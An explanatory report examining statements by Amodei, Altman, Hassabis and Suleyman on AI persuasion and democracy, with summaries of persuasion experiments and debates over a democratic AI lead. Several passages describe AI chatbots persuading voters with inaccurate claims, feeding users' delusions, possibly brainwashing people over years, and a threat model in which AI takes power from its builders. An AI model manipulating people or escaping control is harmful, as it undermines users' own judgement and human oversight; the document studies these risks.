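# What AI Company Leaders Have Said About AI, Persuasion and Democracy

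## The four leaders and how to read their statements

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman have led companies that build some of the world's most widely used AI systems, including the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Since 2023, all four have said publicly that AI could affect how free societies inform and govern themselves. Between them, they have said that AI could change citizens' minds, that it could make democratic institutions work better, and that control over the most capable systems could give a company or a state power that no electorate can check. Their remarks range from a book to a few words on a conference stage, and all four have a stake in how the public receives AI.

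### The four men

Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. He earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and was vice president of research at OpenAI before he and his sister Daniela left to co-found Anthropic in 2021, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. A photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows the company celebrating its stock-market listing at Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

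Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and his background is in investing in start-ups, not research. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within days.

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer, then a neuroscientist. He founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) recounts. In June 2026 he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. By October, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) called him the company's co-founder and chair, and The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* names his successor. Some later news stories still call him chief executive.

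Suleyman co-founded DeepMind too, then the start-up Inflection AI, and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI. He does not run all of Microsoft's AI products. Constantin (2026) reported in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* that Jacob Andreou is in charge of the Copilot assistant.

What these leaders say matters because they see new systems before the public does, and because they or their colleagues decide how those systems respond to political questions. With audiences this large, a small choice about how a chatbot answers can affect many people. The four do not have equal say in such choices. Hassabis, as chair, presumably has less to do with daily product decisions than he did in the spring.

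### The main statements

- March 2023: Altman, television interview with Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News.
- May 2023: Altman, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on the oversight of AI.
- September 2023: Suleyman, *The Coming Wave*, a book written with Michael Bhaskar.
- October 2023: Altman, a post on X about AI and persuasion.
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay.
- January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay and sequel to the one of 2024.
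- April 2026: Altman, reflections published after an attack on his home.
- June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay.
- June 2026: Hassabis, conversation with Jonathan Levin at Stanford.
- September 2026: Altman, remarks at the United Nations Security Council.
- October 2026: Altman, interview with Politico.
- November 2026: Altman, *The New York Times'* DealBook Summit.
- November 2026: Amodei, a post on X answering a report by the news site Axios.

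Altman has the most entries, Suleyman's book is the longest single work, and Amodei's entries are mostly long essays. His January 2026 essay runs to 38 pages, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A long essay gives readers more reasoning to examine and more to hold against the author later. Hassabis appears to have said the least on the subject, but his silence on a question isn't evidence of what he thinks about it.

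### Persuasion and self-government

Suppose a voter has to decide on a ballot measure that would let her city borrow money for a new bus line, and she asks a chatbot what the measure would do.

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or intends by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. If the chatbot sets out the cost and the likely number of passengers, and she moves from undecided to "no", it has persuaded her, even if she asked for the information and every sentence was true.

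*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The chatbot might invent a figure for the tax increase, or keep returning to the fear of losing her home that she expressed in earlier conversations. An answer that contains only true sentences but leaves out the best argument for the bus line is harder to classify. She asked for an explanation and got one side's case, and the chatbot deceived her if it let her think the answer covered both sides.

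*Propaganda* is organised persuasion of a population in the interest of a government, party or company, and it need not involve lying. One slanted answer to one voter is not propaganda, but it would be if the chatbot's maker stood to gain from the measure's defeat and tuned the answers for everyone in the city.

Her *information environment* is the set of sources from which she learns about public affairs: the official voter guide, the local paper, her neighbours and the chatbot. A bad answer from the chatbot does less damage if her other sources are good and she still uses them.

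*Self-government* means citizens forming their own judgements and, through them, controlling those who hold power. It can fail because votes reflect somebody else's judgement, or because the people in charge can ignore the result even when voters judge well, so the leaders' remarks about who controls AI belong beside their remarks about persuasion.

### Four kinds of statement

The leaders make claims of very different kinds, often within one paragraph, and each needs its own test.

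A forecast is a claim about the future that later events can prove right or wrong. In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI, his term for AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies, could come as early as 2026. Even with a date, this forecast is hard to judge because he wrote "could." Leaders also revise their forecasts. In June 2026 Suleyman reversed an earlier prediction about white-collar work and said that over the next 18 months AI would automate mundane tasks without taking over the jobs (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*).

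A conditional hope is a statement about what could happen if people act well. For example, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI could give liberty firmer guarantees than it has ever had "if we react quickly and meet the moment". A bad outcome can't refute such a statement, because whoever made it can always reply that people reacted slowly. Readers can still ask whether the condition is realistic and whether the good result would follow from it.

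A policy proposal is a recommendation about what governments should do, such as Amodei's call in the same essay for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Readers can judge a proposal on its merits, though it is also fair to ask whether the leader's company spends anything to get it adopted.

A company commitment is a statement about what the speaker's own firm will do, such as Anthropic's pledge to cover the electricity price increases that its data centres cause. Commitments are the only kind of statement that binds the speaker, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps them. Contradictions also matter most in commitments. *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes conflicting promises from OpenAI and advises interviewers to spend their time pressing Altman for clear answers about them.

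Many of the leaders' statements fit none of the four categories. For example, Altman said in November 2026, "I want people to have the agency over the future." This expresses a value rather than a prediction, and although a listener might hear it as a commitment, Altman didn't make one.

### How far to discount for commercial interest

All four men gain, in money or standing, if the public believes that AI is powerful and that their own company can be trusted with it. How much this should count against a statement depends on whether the listener has to take the speaker's word for it. When Amodei makes an argument, his shares in Anthropic have no bearing on whether it is sound, and anyone can check the reasoning, but his interest matters a good deal when he reports what an unreleased model can do. Yet these men are worth hearing in large part because of the reports that outsiders are least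 able to check. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, relays an account from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that employees had questioned whether some internal models could be released safely.

A warning can serve the speaker's interests, as a promise can, even when it seems to go against them. Altman told Jarvis in 2023 that people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of its technology. The New Atlantis took this as a way of saying that the company was worrying in the right way, while something could still be done. The warning was also a reassurance, and it advertised the strength of the product. Policy proposals can also serve the speaker's company. Amodei's call for tighter controls on chip exports to China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But the testing regime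 he proposed in June 2026 would let the government block Anthropic's own models, and it would spare small competitors because it applies only above a threshold of computing power. He may well be right about both, but only the testing proposal would plainly require his own company to give something up.

Amodei opened his 2024 essay on AI's benefits by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about them. He argued that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people do, so talking about risks makes more difference. He also thought that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists", or seem to be distracting people from the harms, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for promoting what you already own. He disliked how some AI leaders talk as if they were prophets leading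 their people to salvation, and he thought that a science-fiction tone made the public take the subject less seriously.

The argument from leverage depends on the premise that the basic development of AI is more or less inevitable, which is convenient for anyone who sells it. If the premise is true, one more company building AI changes little, but if it is false, Anthropic's own work helps make that development happen. Restraint about AI's benefits only partly answers the suspicion of propaganda. Persuasion is propaganda because of its organisation and the interest behind it, so steady warnings could qualify as easily as steady promises.

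By June 2026 the public mood had turned against the industry, and some of Amodei's peers were saying that AI needed "better marketing". Amodei rejected this completely. He wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that their concern is democratic accountability working as it should. This is a more respectful view of the public than his peers', and an awkward one for someone selling AI. There are two reasons not to take it entirely at face value. In the same passage, he welcomes the backlash as part of an opening for the policies he favours. He also trusts some complaints less than others, calling hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic anxieties. Yet in a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 77 percent of Americans were worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, which suggests that many of them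 mean the complaint literally.

The leaders also accuse one another of salesmanship. On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere were objecting. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they used phrases such as "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Suleyman, who heads a competitor, agreed with Amodei.

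Amodei's earlier remarks are more mixed than his reply. Mills quotes him saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. He did distinguish between letting AI govern society and letting it carry out a task such as driving a car, and he had said before that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. These positions are compatible, and the dispute seems to be more about emphasis than substance.

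The leaders' conduct is a better test of their statements than consistency is, and none of them looks good by it. Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, points out that Suleyman calls AI that improves AI a dangerous capability while Microsoft races towards the frontier and puts AI agents on Windows computers. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues more broadly that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, so talk of democratic governance conflicts with the work itself. The leaders' best defence is that they face competition. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) presents, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the laboratories and called for "smart regulation". A leader who believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing can warn and build without hypocrisy, but the public can then learn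 very little from his warning about what his company will do.

Kate Aronoff, a writer at *The New Republic*, thinks the public pays too much attention to these opinions. She was responding to Altman's October 2026 interview with Politico, in which he said that the world should accept some "bad things" for the sake of AI's benefits, though not "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that discussion of chief executives' views and moral character suits them because it displaces discussion of regulating their companies. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) had made a similar point in April, arguing that the industry will demand scale and speed no matter who leads it.

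She is surely right about Altman's character. Mother Jones (2026) summarises a *New Yorker* investigation whose reporters spoke to more than 100 people, most of whom described him as having an unrelenting drive for power. One former board member, Sue Yoon, thought he was less a schemer than a man able to believe his own changing sales pitches. Even an accurate account of his character would not settle who should test new models or what a chatbot may tell a voter about a ballot measure, and the rules on such questions should work even when executives are dishonest.

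Her argument has less force against statements about regulation. Altman and Amodei disagree on that subject, and *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that their disagreement was part of the news in the same Politico interview. Such a disagreement is useful to legislators because it shows which rules one leading company would accept and another would resist. Where legislators have not yet set rules, the companies decide for themselves how their chatbots handle political questions, and their leaders' public statements are one of the few clues to how they will decide.

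## Could AI talk citizens into their opinions?

Altman and Amodei have described three ways AI could change citizens' opinions. A campaign or a foreign government could use AI to persuade voters one at a time. An assistant that has known someone for years could gradually shape that person's opinions on behalf of whoever controls it. Or a chatbot that much of the world uses could shift opinion without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested campaign-style persuasion far more thoroughly than persuasion that is accidental or happens over a long relationship. They have found that AI can change people's opinions considerably in ten minutes, but that most of the change is gone within months.

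### Deliberate campaigns

Altman raised this worry repeatedly in 2023. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Josh Hawley described research from MIT and Google in which a language model, given the news that a group follows, predicted how that group would answer opinion surveys. He asked what would happen when companies, campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to decide what to tell voters. Altman replied that this was one of his "areas of greatest concern" (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). He thought the danger was broader than Hawley had described, because models could manipulate people one at a time through "interactive disinformation".

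In such a campaign, the model might start by guessing a voter's views from whatever the campaign knows about her. It would then open a conversation, perhaps by text message, with the argument most likely to appeal to her. If she objected, it could answer her, which a leaflet or a television advertisement can't do. Human canvassers can do this too, but they are expensive and get tired, whereas software can hold many conversations on the same evening.

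In August 2023 Altman wrote on X that "personalized 1:1 persuasion", combined with realistic AI-made media, would be "a powerful force" in elections, as Futurism reported. In a post that October, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he said he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In May 2024, in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI*, he acknowledged that the predicted flood of misinformation had not arrived, and said that platforms and societies had built defences against the familiar kinds. He wanted more of the monitoring to focus on one-to-one persuasion, which he thought might be possible only with AI.

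In 2023 he mostly proposed raising awareness. He told the senators that people need to know when they are talking to an AI, and he called for some regulation and public education. He also compared the problem to Photoshop, which fooled people for a while until they learned that images could be doctored. The comparison suits deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), because voters who know about fakes can be wary of what they see and hear. It suits arguments less well, because voters can know that chatbots argue well and still not know which of their arguments are bad.

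### What one conversation can do

Three sets of experiments measure the effect of a single conversation. In each, people rated their views, exchanged text messages with an AI instructed to persuade them, and rated their views again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a randomly assigned candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises their study, and *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results by country. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters, and followed up with participants months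 later (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

| Experiment | Participants | Shift on a 0–100 scale, straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 UK adults | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month, for the one model followed up |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians, 2,118 Poles | US: 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters, 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters. Canada and Poland: about 10 among opposition voters | About a third after a month (US) |
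| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 people, of whom 2,782 re-rated their attitudes later | 12.9 points among those who re-rated | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

These effects are large by political standards. Waldron puts the shift towards Harris at roughly four times that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. It was still much smaller than the shifts in Canada and Poland, perhaps because Americans already knew a lot about both candidates. In another of Lin's experiments, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, which fits that explanation. Chatbots can probably sway voters more easily on a local question, such as borrowing for a bus line, than on the choice of a president.

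The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it supplies. In the 2026 experiments it beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI wrote almost 300 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had by then practised against it.

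This largely bears out Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion, at least in text. The method was more ordinary than the phrase suggests, since the AI made more points than a person has time to type. It is harder to judge whether this came "well before" superhuman general intelligence, because people disagree about what would count as such intelligence.

His emphasis on *personalised* persuasion has less support. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of giving models information about each participant, and none added more than one point to the persuasive effect. Conversation mattered much more. Talking with an AI persuaded people 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

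The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. In the 2025 experiments, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent when researchers told one version of GPT-4o to fill its arguments with facts. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be a by-product of making many claims, so a campaign could end up deceiving voters without telling a model to lie.

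Disclosure, the remedy Altman recommended to the Senate, seems to offer little protection. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), but it still swayed them. Suspicion of bias may offer more protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to argue people out of economic misconceptions and had less success when they thought it was politically biased. So a label naming the campaign behind a chatbot might help more than one that only says "AI".

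AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 UK adults, found sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing real petitions with a name and email address. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more to Save the Children than those who had talked to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. That is only partly reassuring for elections, because a campaign needs the effect to last only until polling day.

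*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a test on three policy issues in which some participants talked to a chatbot and others watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the video. If that result is typical, a campaign has little reason to try to get voters into a long chat.

### From a conversation to an election

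All these figures come from people who talked with a chatbot, usually because researchers paid them to take part. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, told Waldron that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is hard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of voters have a conversation with an AI that moves them by 10 points, and the other 95 percent don't move at all. The average across the electorate then moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If the conversations happen a month before the vote and a third of the effect survives, less than 0.2 points remain. A rival campaign with equally good AI could cancel even that. A half-point shift in votes can decide a close race, but these are points on an attitude scale and may not produce an equal shift in votes.

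The 2024 elections give some support to the sceptics. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated AI's influence on those elections and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. They give three reasons, which they repeat in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*: mass persuasion is inherently hard, campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, and targeting messages with AI has limited effect. The experiments on personalisation support the claim about targeting.

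Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who recounts this for The Future of Free Speech, adds that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in the countries it examined, including the UK and France. This is good evidence that societies can cope with deepfakes of the quality seen in 2024. But because the best-known incidents that year involved fakes rather than conversations with AI, they provide only weak evidence about the one-to-one persuasion that Altman was by then more worried about.

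Conversation with AI had become more common by the November 2026 midterms. That summer, Hendrix (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people were using chatbots to find election information as well as to create it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from the same year that campaigns were using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

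It is much harder to find out whether any of this changed votes. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive of AI-made political material that researchers built partly by asking campaigns for it directly. An archive like this shows how campaigns use AI, and spending figures show how much they spent on AI-made advertisements, but neither shows that any voters changed their minds. To find that out, someone would have to choose at random which voters received the AI's messages and then compare how the two groups voted. Until someone does, the midterms are evidence that campaigns have adopted AI, but little evidence of how well it persuades voters.

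### An assistant that knows you for years

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei cites "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot feeds a user's delusions, and people's attachments to "AI girlfriends" as signs that today's models already have a powerful psychological influence. He writes that much stronger models, if they were part of people's daily lives and could study and influence them over months or years, could probably end up "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people" into any ideology, and that an unscrupulous leader could use them to secure loyalty and suppress dissent. He thinks this would be far more powerful than any influence the Chinese government might have through TikTok. He calls mass propaganda by a democracy against its own citizens entirely illegitimate, and argues that mass propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity.

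Chatbot-related psychosis is a weak starting point for this argument. Altman has called it "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing", and an effect on a few vulnerable people is little evidence of how AI would affect most people. The step from "many" to "most" is unsupported and appears only as a question.

The experiments don't refute Amodei either, because they barely test his scenario. Personalisation added less than a point, but the models knew only a participant's opinion, her reasons for it and at most nine facts about her, such as her age and party. An assistant she had used for years might also know whose advice she takes and what she is afraid of. She would also trust it, whereas participants in the 2026 experiments had never dealt with their persuaders before. The rapid fading of the effect suggests that people drift back to their old views once the conversations stop, but with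 a daily assistant the conversations would continue. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. The influence could build up, or people could tire of it.

Amodei's scenario is much more plausible under a dictatorship, the kind of government he mainly has in mind, because a dictator who controls the assistant may well control the newspapers too and make people's neighbours afraid to talk. In a democracy, newspapers and neighbours can contradict the assistant, and the company that runs it might be best placed to try to sway people, a risk that Amodei acknowledges. When Hawley asked in 2023 about AI trained on personal data, Altman said that OpenAI had no advertising business and so was not trying to build profiles of its users. By October 2025 he expected the company to try advertising at some point. Advertising need not lead to political manipulation,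 but it removes the reason he gave for not worrying.

### Accidental persuasion

Altman made that remark about advertising in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Near the end he described a danger he found "much scarier and more interesting" than criminals misusing AI or AI deliberately seizing power. In his scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which picks up a slant from those conversations. It passes the slant on to its users, and their later conversations feed it back to the model. Eventually the model convinces people of something without the company or the model intending it.

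Altman did not explain where the slant would come from, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him in 2023, had pointed to training data as a possible source. Marcus told the senators that chatbots might unintentionally manipulate people in ways that depend on that data, and that outsiders could not judge the risk because they didn't know what GPT-4 was trained on.

Cowen was not very worried. He said that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". Altman replied that he hoped Cowen was right. In the 2026 experiments, people were easier to persuade at first than Cowen suggested. Of those who began by opposing a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI. Months later, though, only about a seventh of the average effect was left, so Cowen was closer to right about lasting persuasion.

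His objection misses part of Altman's point, because accidental persuasion doesn't require anyone to be easy to persuade. In the illustration above, a 10-point shift among 5 percent of voters moved the electorate by half a point, and a 1-point shift among half of all voters would do the same. A campaign has to find its audience and hold its attention, whereas people come to a popular chatbot on their own, day after day. No opponent counters an accidental slant, because nobody knows it exists. Competition between chatbots would help if their slants differed, but much less if the companies trained them on similar material.

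None of the three sets of experiments tests this, because the researchers told the models what to argue for. A proper test would randomly assign people to different assistants, give the assistants no political instructions, and compare the users' opinions after a year or more. It would be slow and expensive, and the companies would probably replace the models before it ended. Even a clear result would need interpreting, since some of the change might come from people learning true things. The worrying case for self-government is that millions of people arrive at the same opinion because they asked the same source, and each believes she worked it out for herself.

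### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks in its models and the safeguards each one requires. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four tracked categories, but the April 2025 revision removed it. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its terms of use, which barred political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

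Those measures make sense against a campaign that uses ChatGPT, but they do nothing about one that runs its own model. Hackenburg and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is feasible. They used extra training to make a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The measures also don't help with accidental persuasion, in which no user breaks any terms. Altman described accidental persuasion to Cowen six months after OpenAI had taken persuasion off its list. Testing models before release could at least show which way they lean. The University of Birmingham quotes Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, as saying that her teams keep working on more robust tests of persuasiveness.

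## How AI might strengthen democracy

Of the four leaders, Amodei has given the fullest account of how AI could help democracy, in the "Peace and governance" section of his 2024 essay. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but saw "no strong reason" to believe it would favour democracy or peace in the same way, since AI can help both sides of a conflict. If anything, he worried that dictators had more to gain, because AI would probably make propaganda and surveillance much better. He called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

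He thinks AI could weaken dictatorships if democracies get powerful AI first, and could make existing democracies fairer if they use it well.

### The argument from a democratic lead

Amodei's argument about dictatorships begins with a coalition of democracies getting ahead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. He called this the "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed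 to have won.

Second, the democracies use their lead to win the information war. They counter propaganda from autocracies and give people there news and AI services that censors can't block or monitor.

Third, Amodei thinks authoritarian rule could weaken from within. He expects people with better health, education and mental well-being to be less drawn to authoritarian leaders, and he thinks there is a good chance that free information undermines those leaders too.

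If all three steps succeed, AI favours democracy because democracies had it first. But someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones worked, should put the chance of all three succeeding at only about one in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

### Racing for the lead

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, disputed the first step. He argued that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He also argued that people are closer to building AI that matches humans at essentially all mental tasks than to knowing how to control it. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes because the AI takes power from whoever built it. He predicted an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

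Tegmark wants countries to build only "tool AI", his term for AI that people can control, under national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to show with numbers that a more general system was safe before releasing it. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine, and that they could then press other countries to follow.

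Tegmark and Amodei disagree partly about which danger is greater. Someone has good reason to accept a race if they think engineers will probably learn to control AI and an AI-powered dictatorship could last forever. The two also differ on what China would do if the West held back. Tegmark's plan requires both governments to believe the danger is real, though not to trust each other, and he offers little evidence that they would believe it.

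He is right that speed was the weak point of the 2024 proposal, which did not say how the coalition would keep its own AI under control while "scaling quickly". Amodei's June 2026 version is better, because members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. They would also share chips, defend one another with AI and reject AI-powered repression. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. But this is still a plan for winning a race. A lead gives time for safety work only if the leader is willing to slow down, and the proposal doesn't commit the coalition to pausing development.

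Altman made a similar case in *The Washington Post* in July 2024, three months before Amodei's essay. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he described a choice between AI that the United States and its allies spread around the world and AI that authoritarian governments use to entrench their power, with "no third option". He called for strong security to protect the coalition's lead, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, new institutions to set global norms, and far more power plants and data centres, which OpenAI needs whether or not they help democracy.

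Altman seems to have used "democratic AI" to mean AI that democracies build and share. Voters may not control such AI, and it may not help them govern themselves. Amodei's argument is more careful because he treats a democratic lead as only the first step. Tegmark's plan, whatever its faults, is a third option.

### Free information and dictators

Amodei imagines everyone carrying a superhumanly skilled AI version of Srđa Popović that no dictator can block. Popović helped topple Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people. The idea depends on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A thousand people in a town may all despise their ruler but stay home because none of them can tell whether others would join a protest. The AI might help one of them plan a first protest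 that takes little effort or risk to join and is awkward for the police to punish.

But a private adviser can't create common knowledge on its own. If a citizen learns from her phone that her neighbours are angry, she still doesn't know that they have heard the same about her. That takes a public signal, such as the blank sheets of paper that Chinese protesters held up in November 2022 against the country's covid lockdowns. The protesters helped to change the policy, though the political system stayed as it was. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that the government eased the restrictions sharply within weeks, but also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of what they had done.

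An AI version of Popović on people's phones would also be propaganda if foreign governments supplied it, even if everything it told people were true. In 2024 Amodei thought democracies probably wouldn't need to deliver propaganda, only to counter attacks and unblock information. By January 2026 he wanted their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. If they used such an AI to do this, a dictator could truthfully tell his citizens that it was a tool of a foreign power.

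In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people had once hoped the internet and social media would dissolve authoritarian rule, but that this hadn't happened. He would like to try again, perhaps with a personal AI that defends its user against surveillance and that a regime can't suppress without losing power. He said he didn't know whether this would work. He has not explained how such an AI would stay available in a country whose government controls the phone networks and can jail people for owning it. Patel also pointed out that a government like North Korea's might need only mediocre AI to stay in power.

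The same section of Amodei's essay gives a counterexample to the hope that better lives will produce democracy. He recalls that American policymakers expected trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, but that "very much didn't happen". A dictator who handed out the coalition's new medicines might even become more popular.

Anastasopoulos and Lian offer a better reason for optimism. They argue that AI may be less useful to dictators than people fear. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and is right 99 percent of the time. It will catch about ten real threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one in a thousand people it flags is a threat. If officials make the system less sensitive, they miss real opponents. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please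 their superiors. China's covid health codes showed how such a system can lose public trust. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't remove this trade-off. That is true of any system that makes errors, but better AI could greatly reduce the trade-off. With one error per 100,000 people, the same scan would wrongly flag only about ten. Powerful AI could also investigate 10,000 suspects one by one, a task that would overwhelm human officials. Some regimes also care little about whether they punish innocent people.

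Their account of Iran is sobering for both optimists and pessimists about surveillance. AI-equipped cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in January 2026, but the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. By then Iranians almost certainly knew that their neighbours were angry too, but that wasn't enough against a government whose forces were willing to shoot.

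### Courts and rights

Amodei's hopes for existing democracies are more modest, and he holds them loosely. He calls them "somewhat vague ideas" that may be unrealistically utopian.

Amodei begins with the courts. Laws contain phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment" that judges must interpret, and they sometimes do so arbitrarily or with bias. Ordinary software can't interpret such phrases, but Amodei thinks AI is the first technology that can make these fuzzy judgements "in a repeatable and mechanical way". He does not want AI to replace judges, but it might read a case file, compare the proposed sentence with those in similar cases, and warn the judge if the sentence looked unusually harsh. Researchers could also test the AI in ways they can't test a judge, such as giving it the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's race, to see whether its advice changed.

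But a repeatable judgement isn't necessarily fair. A biased AI could harm defendants in every court that used it, not just those who come before one judge. If it learned from past sentencing decisions, it could learn their prejudices too. Amodei hopes that researchers will be able to look inside models for hidden bias, but he says only that a mature science "could conceivably" make this possible. A busy judge might also approve the AI's advice without thinking about it, so that no person has really judged the defendant.

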